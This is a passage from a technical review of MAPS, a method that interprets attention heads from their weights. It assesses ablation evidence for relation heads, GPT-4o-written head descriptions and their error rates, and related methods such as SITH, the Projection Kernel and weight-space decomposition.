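| Llama-3.1 70B, name copying | 205 | 14 | 0.99 → 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 12 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.92 |

The results on country capitals are the most convincing. When 19 heads are removed from Llama-3.1 8B, fewer than 2% of the total, the model fails to name the capitals of most countries but keeps its other abilities. This would be hard to explain if the relation scores were unrelated to how the model finds capitals.

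In the same test for pronouns, removing 154 heads from the 70B Llama model or 35 from the 8B model doesn't reduce accuracy. The pronoun labels are doubtful in the 70B model, where the best head scores 0.33 and the correlation with normal attention is 0.41. That could explain the 70B result but not the 8B one, since the 8B model's best head scores 0.57 and its correlation is 0.79. Other heads or the feed-forward layers may supply the pronoun. Heads acting at the noun's own position may also pass it along, because the experiment leaves earlier positions untouched.

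#### How much the ablations establish

Most of the removed heads score below 15%, the threshold for a relation head. This is true of at least 44 of the 75 heads removed for capitals in Pythia 12B, and at least 191 of the 205 removed for name copying in Llama-3.1 70B. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of heads rather than the threshold. Removing many heads at once makes sense because redundant components can hide one another's importance, as Kadem and Zheng note in their review. But it can't show which of the 75 heads the model relied on for capitals.

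The random comparison may also be too easy to beat. Relation heads sit mostly in the middle and upper layers, and Elhelo and Geva do not say that they drew the random heads from the same layers, so part of the difference could come from where the heads are. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues for comparing heads with others from matching layers, testing on data not used to choose the heads, and using a measure that isn't already near its limit. In GPT-2 small, five heads passed such a test on a copying task, but the evidence that they mattered specifically for that task was weak (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a rerun).

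The MAPS experiment also falls short on the other two points. It tests the model on the same word pairs that it used to rank the heads. Finding the heads with half of the countries and testing on the other half would be a stronger design. The experiment also measures accuracy, which can stay at 0.98 even when the model gives a much lower probability to the right pronoun.

Elhelo and Geva accepted a control task only if fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads were also relation heads for it. This made it more likely that removing those heads would hurt the target task more than the control. The results therefore show only that removing capital heads does little harm to tasks that rely on other heads. Four of the ten relations in Pythia 6.9B and three of the ten in GPT-2 xl had no suitable control task. For past tenses in Pythia 12B, the only control started at an accuracy of 0.03, so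 its accuracy could hardly fall.

Different relations may often share heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied how a true but irrelevant fact can mislead Llama-3.1 8B. For example, after reading that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability as the capital of China. For each of 19 relations, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best counters this effect, then repeated the search on a mixture of relations. The set found with the mixture worked slightly better on average than the sets found for each relation. Heads found in few of the separate searches had almost no effect. These heads respond to distracting context and may not be the ones MAPS finds, but the study shows that a search using one relation can find mostly general-purpose heads.

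Setting a head's output to zero is a crude intervention. The usual output may be far from zero, so later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training. Kadem and Zheng describe a common alternative, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset. When a model seems to repair itself after losing a head, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some of the apparent repair to heads that were already pushing in the opposite direction in the intact model.

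### Being able to do something and being used for it

A relation label could mean that a head can perform an operation, or that the model uses the head for that operation on a given input. The restricted correlations support the claim about ability, and do so well for most relations. The ablations show that the model depends on some of the top-ranked heads for certain prompts. Neither test shows that a head performs its labeled operation in a particular sentence.

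Finding that out requires measuring what the head writes during a run. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) do this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, using questions about a sentence hidden in a long text, where the answer depends on the sentence's meaning and can't be found by matching words. They calculate how much each head adds to the correct answer's score from each position, which is the product $a_j\,\mathbf{x}_j W_{VO}\mathbf{u}_t$ above. They then add up the contributions from the hidden sentence and subtract the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text.

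In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads that Gema and colleagues' method scored highest lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the heads picked by the best existing detector, which looks for heads that attend to the token the model then generates, lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. When Gema and colleagues kept their procedure but used only the attention weights, the measure fell only to 0.148, so what the heads write carries extra information. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the attention-only version picked the more damaging heads.

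They also disabled heads that promote the right answer mainly by reading from other parts of the text. This barely affected performance, even though those heads' contributions were just as large. So a head can write the correct token without being important for the task, and its importance depends partly on where it reads from, which $M$ doesn't capture. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads from their attention on real inputs and calculates a copying score separately from the weights.

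Even a score based on running the model may not identify the heads that matter individually. In Qwen3-8B, only two of Gema and colleagues' top ten heads stayed in the top ten when each head's causal effect was measured directly. They advise treating the selected heads as a group that works together. The heads MAPS ranks highest call for the same caution, since Elhelo and Geva also validated them only in groups.

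A head's role can also change from task to task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied small Pythia models on puzzles in which a hidden rule assigns the label A or B to pairs of digits. Some heads supported the correct label and others opposed it. In Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads weakened the model's preference for the correct label, removing the opposing heads strengthened it by about as much, and removing both groups had almost no net effect. An ablation that seems to do nothing, like the one for pronouns in Llama, could therefore hide contributions that cancel out. For instance, a head that promotes "he" for every noun would help with "father" and hurt with "mother".

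Wang then tested the same opposing heads on antonyms. Removing them as a group lowered the correct answer's score, so on this task they had been helping. This is compatible with a fixed table like $M$, because its rows for digits and letters can be quite different from its rows for adjectives. But "supports" and "suppresses" describe a head's effect on a given task, so a label from one list of word pairs may not predict the head's effect on another list.

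Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applies a stricter test to such labels by checking whether copying a head's output into another prompt also transfers the operation it supposedly carries. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head seemed to be involved in adding clock times. It belonged to a set of five whose removal damaged time problems far more than other tasks, and restoring its normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the copied output came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target prompt. The head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

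Quirke tested heads in three models, and none transferred an operation cleanly. The method detected a known task signal when the new prompt left the task open, but the same signal couldn't override an explicit instruction to do something else. A head could therefore carry a transferable operation and still fail the test.

MAPS makes a different kind of claim, since a capital head is supposed to turn a country into its capital and need not carry an instruction to do so. A similar test could still check this. One could take the head's output from a prompt that asks for the capital of France, insert it into a prompt about Egypt, and measure how much it promotes "Paris". One could then repeat this with the head's output from a prompt that mentions France but has nothing to do with capitals. If both outputs promote "Paris" equally, the head promotes "Paris" whenever it reads "France", whether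 or not the model has been asked for a capital.

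## What can MAPS find when no operation is named in advance?

Relation scores only find operations that somebody has thought to list. None of the 20 lists would reveal a head that turns weeks into months, for example. To find such heads, Elhelo and Geva take one head, pick out the tokens it acts on most strongly, look up what it maps them to, and ask a language model whether the mappings show a pattern.

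### Which rows to read

A head's table has too many rows for anyone to read them all. Dar and colleagues took the largest entries in the whole table. This favours tokens with long embeddings, and most of the selected entries can come from a few rows. The entry for source token $s$ and target token $t$ is $\mathbf{e}_s W_{VO}\mathbf{u}_t$, so doubling the length of $\mathbf{e}_s$ doubles every entry in its row.

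Elhelo and Geva choose the source tokens first, using a saliency ratio:

$$\sigma_t(W_{VO}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t W_{VO}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t\rVert}$$

This is the length of the token's vector after the head transforms it, divided by its length before. Doubling the embedding doubles both lengths, so the ratio depends only on the embedding's direction. They then take the same number of targets from each chosen row, so that no single row supplies most of them.

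The two methods pick out almost entirely different mappings. In GPT-2 xl, their average Jaccard similarity (the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined) is 0.01. Two equal-sized sets with that score share about 2% of their items.

The ratio corrects only for the length of source embeddings. Raw scores still determine how targets rank within a row, so a token could appear in many rows just because its unembedding vector is long.

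### From 30 tokens to a description

The pipeline takes the 30 tokens with the highest saliency ratios, finds the five highest-scoring targets for each, and passes the tokens and their targets to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Elhelo and Geva prompted GPT-4o to write one sentence about the source tokens and one about the clearest pattern, or just the word "Unclear". GPT-4o sometimes wrote a long explanation of why it found no clear pattern, so they counted any answer containing the string "clear" as finding none. This may have thrown out a few real descriptions.

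The table shows some of the lines for two heads. Repeated words are different tokens, for example with and without a space in front.

| Head | Source token | Top five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, 16.11 | week | month, months, months, months, season |
| | month | year, Year, year, Year, yearly |
| | years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
| GPT-2 xl, 26.2 | Jedi | lightsaber, Jedi, Kenobi, droid, Skywalker |
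| | Klingon | starship, Starfleet, Klingon, Trek, Starship |
| | Skyrim | Skyrim, Magicka, Bethesda, Elven, Hearth |

GPT-4o described head 16.11 as linking periods of time to related and often longer ones, and head 26.2 as linking science fiction and fantasy terms to others from the same or related fictional worlds. Head 16.11's operation has a direction, since "week" leads to "month" and "month" to "year". Head 26.2's is closer to a topic, because the head promotes words related to the input word, including the input word itself, and "Jedi" has no obvious single right answer.

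Elhelo and Geva classified 107 of the heads with patterns. They labelled 38% semantic, like these two, and 36% algorithmic, such as capitalising a word. The other 26% were linguistic, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition".

GPT-4o receives only the list of tokens, not the weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about another network directly from that network's weights, but so far only for toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

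### How many of the descriptions are right?

Elhelo and Geva ran the pipeline on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The rate per layer was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

Five graduate students then checked 272 of the heads. They counted a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lines and involved the targets. A list of country names mapped to unrelated words would not qualify. In 80% of cases, the students and GPT-4o agreed about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. It described 95% of the patterns that they did see, and they rated fewer than 2% of the descriptions as poor.

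These figures considerably lower the headline number of 62%. If GPT-4o is wrong about 20% of heads, and 87% of those errors are invented patterns, then about 17% of all heads have a false description. Subtracting them leaves about 45% with a described pattern that people can also see. Sample size alone could shift this estimate by four or five points either way. Using the 95% figure instead gives about 49%. In both calculations, roughly a quarter of the descriptions are of patterns that aren't there.

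Even 45% may be too high, because the students saw GPT-4o's description when they judged the list, and a suggested pattern is easier to see. In the earlier study of feed-forward layers, students found concepts in random vectors too. Elhelo and Geva tested random matrices with their relation lists, but they don't report doing so with this pipeline. They also ran the models to check the relation scores, but not to check whether heads behave as GPT-4o's descriptions suggest.

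A stricter check would test each description on material that wasn't used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do this for single weights. They set a weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short program that detects such places. The description passes if restoring the weight only at the places the program detects recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers little.

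In Pythia-70m, a dense model, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text used to write the description. Only 5% passed on new text, and 0.4% passed reliably over ten further samples. The reliable rate was 1.5% in a second dense model, and 15% and 9.6% in two models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. A single weight in a dense model is a much less promising unit to describe than a head, so MAPS descriptions may fail far less often. But the drop from 12% to 0.4% shows that a description can fit the examples it was written from and still fail on others. A quick version of this test for MAPS would be to write the description from the 30 most salient tokens and check it on the next 30.

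### Global and specific heads

Elhelo and Geva also use the saliency ratio to estimate how general a head's function is. They calculate the ratio for every token in the vocabulary and measure how skewed the values are. High skewness means the head acts strongly on a few tokens and weakly on the rest. For outputs, they find the top target in every row and divide the number of different targets by the vocabulary size. A head that mapped every token to the end-of-text token would score almost zero, while one that capitalised every word would score about 25% in GPT-2 xl and 16% in Pythia 6.9B.

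In both models, skewness rises and then falls sharply within the early layers before levelling off. The range of outputs mostly shrinks from layer to layer, then increases slightly at the end. These trends suggest that early heads act on relatively few inputs, while deeper heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs.

If so, the pipeline has a problem with deeper heads. Thirty tokens are about 0.06% of the vocabulary. When saliency isn't very skewed, the top 30 tokens may be only slightly more salient than the thousands just below them, and a description based on those 30 could cover only a small part of what the head does.

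### Several functions under one label

The pipeline produces one description per head, but many heads have more than one function. If a head both copies names and maps countries to capitals, the pipeline might describe either function, depending on which tokens the head amplifies most.

A way around this is to split the head before describing it. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, do so for CLIP, a type of model that places images and captions in a shared space. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition to each head's matrix:

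$$W_{VO} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \mathbf{p}_i \mathbf{q}_i^T$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, not a saliency ratio. It sets how strongly the term maps its input direction $\mathbf{p}_i$ to its output direction $\mathbf{q}_i$.

An image patch isn't an entry in a fixed vocabulary, so there is no list of source tokens from which to build $M$. Gentile and colleagues instead project each direction into CLIP's shared space and describe it with phrases from a large pool of concepts. Choosing the nearest phrase works badly when the pool has no exact match. A direction for red apples might come out as "red" or "apple", depending on which is slightly closer. So they add phrases one at a time, giving each candidate $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ the score

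$$\langle \mathbf{r}, \boldsymbol{\gamma}\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\langle \boldsymbol{\gamma}, \boldsymbol{\gamma}_j\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the part of the direction still unexplained and $S$ is the set of phrases already chosen. The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards phrases that fit with the others, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

They tested SITH on the last four of 24 layers in a CLIP image model with 16 heads per layer. Each head splits into 64 directions. For the strongest direction in one head, the phrases included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Raising or lowering individual singular values made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and to unsafe content, and improved its image classification. They also found that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing directions and adds few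 new ones.

SITH needs no images or training, but it needs a text encoder that shares a space with the image model and a pool that covers the relevant concepts. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular to one another, so they may not match a head's real functions if those functions overlap.

### Early layers and operations without token pairs

$M$ can only represent an operation as pairs of single tokens, so Elhelo and Geva expect it to miss idioms and anything that depends on position. For example, the $M$ of a head that always copies the preceding token would look like that of any other copying head, because the information that makes it look one place back is in $W_{QK}$, not in $M$.

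MAPS also has difficulty with early layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that heads there may compute general-purpose features for later layers to use, which multiplying by $U$ would not reveal. This doesn't explain the low rates in the last layers, whose outputs are closest to $U$. For early layers, they propose using linear maps that translate early vectors into the form the final layer expects, or patching, which inserts a vector into another run of a model to see what it produces. The test of SITH on CLIP covered only late layers, so it doesn't resolve the difficulty with early ones either.

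If early heads produce output for later heads to use, it makes sense to compare heads directly with each other, without using tokens. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do this for all four of a head's matrices, including the query and key matrices that make up $W_{QK}$. In GPT-2 small, each of the four reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. When an earlier head writes into the subspace that a later head's key matrix reads, it can influence which positions the later head attends to.

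The Projection Kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{S}') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The first angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Identical subspaces score 64 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two random subspaces of this size would score $64^2/768$ on average, or about 5.3.

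Elhage and colleagues had already proposed a Composition Score for the same purpose, but it gives more weight to directions along which the matrices act strongly, so a few directions can dominate the score. The two measures rank all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. The correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, so the choice of measure matters most for the pairs a researcher would want to look at.

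Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the Projection Kernel with the Composition Score on connections that earlier research had found between heads. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, rely on previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token. In a two-layer model, the Projection Kernel was high for the links from two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head and low for every other pair shown. The Composition Score was high for only one of those links and was noisier overall. In GPT-2 small, the pairs with the highest Projection Kernel included links from previous-token heads to induction heads, and a link to a name mover from a head that helps steer the model away from the repeated name. The Projection Kernel also picked out known connections more clearly than the Composition Score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

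The calculation takes little compute because it needs no text and no training. But it doesn't account for how strongly a head uses each direction, so a direction the head barely uses counts as much as its main one. It can show that two heads could communicate, but not what they communicate or whether they do so on a given input. Among the 20 highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small for links from one head's output to another's value matrix, only one joined two heads with known roles, so Yamagiwa and colleagues had little to interpret.

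### Heads may be the wrong unit

MAPS, SITH and the Projection Kernel all use the architecture's attention heads as their units of analysis. But a model could spread one computation over several heads, and a description of any single head would then miss it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, describes a method that learns its own units.

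The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that, like the terms in SITH, each read one direction and write one direction. The pieces needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each position in a text. Training reduces the number of pieces predicted to matter while keeping the model's output the same, even when an adversary fully or partly switches off any combination of the others. Without the adversary, the method could produce pieces that reproduce the output on particular texts but have nothing to do with how the model works.

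The Goodfire team applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. Most pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. In the second layer, for instance, one query piece and one key piece together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece weakened this behaviour in all of them. Another pair linked forms of "to be" to an earlier "it", as in "it is". $M$ could not show either behaviour, because both concern which tokens heads attend to.

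The team also edited a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, so that the model predicted a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit but other text more.

All this takes much more computation than reading $M$. The network that predicts which pieces matter has about 400 million parameters in its transformer layers alone, six times as many as the model under study. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text only about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The protection against the adversary is also limited, since a longer search finds combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose removal wrecks the output.

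Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, write that scaling the method to large models would take "vast compute". They reduce the computation by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix in a single catch-all piece. For CSS, the language that styles web pages, this took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition. The 1,638 pieces it found reproduced the original model's predictions fairly closely on CSS but did badly on every other language tested.

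In a 12-layer model, they looked for the pieces that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for two Python libraries. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of pieces made the model swap the abbreviations, with almost no effect on other text. Training had not optimised the pieces for swapping, so the result is good evidence that they correspond to something real in the model.

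The units depend on the chosen inputs, though. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 pieces for the same two prompts on which the full decomposition uses 1,708. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this difference to merging, since two pieces that always act together on the chosen inputs can become one. They also found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed mechanisms that duplicate others. MAPS doesn't depend on the choice of text, but it is limited to the heads that the model's architecture defines.
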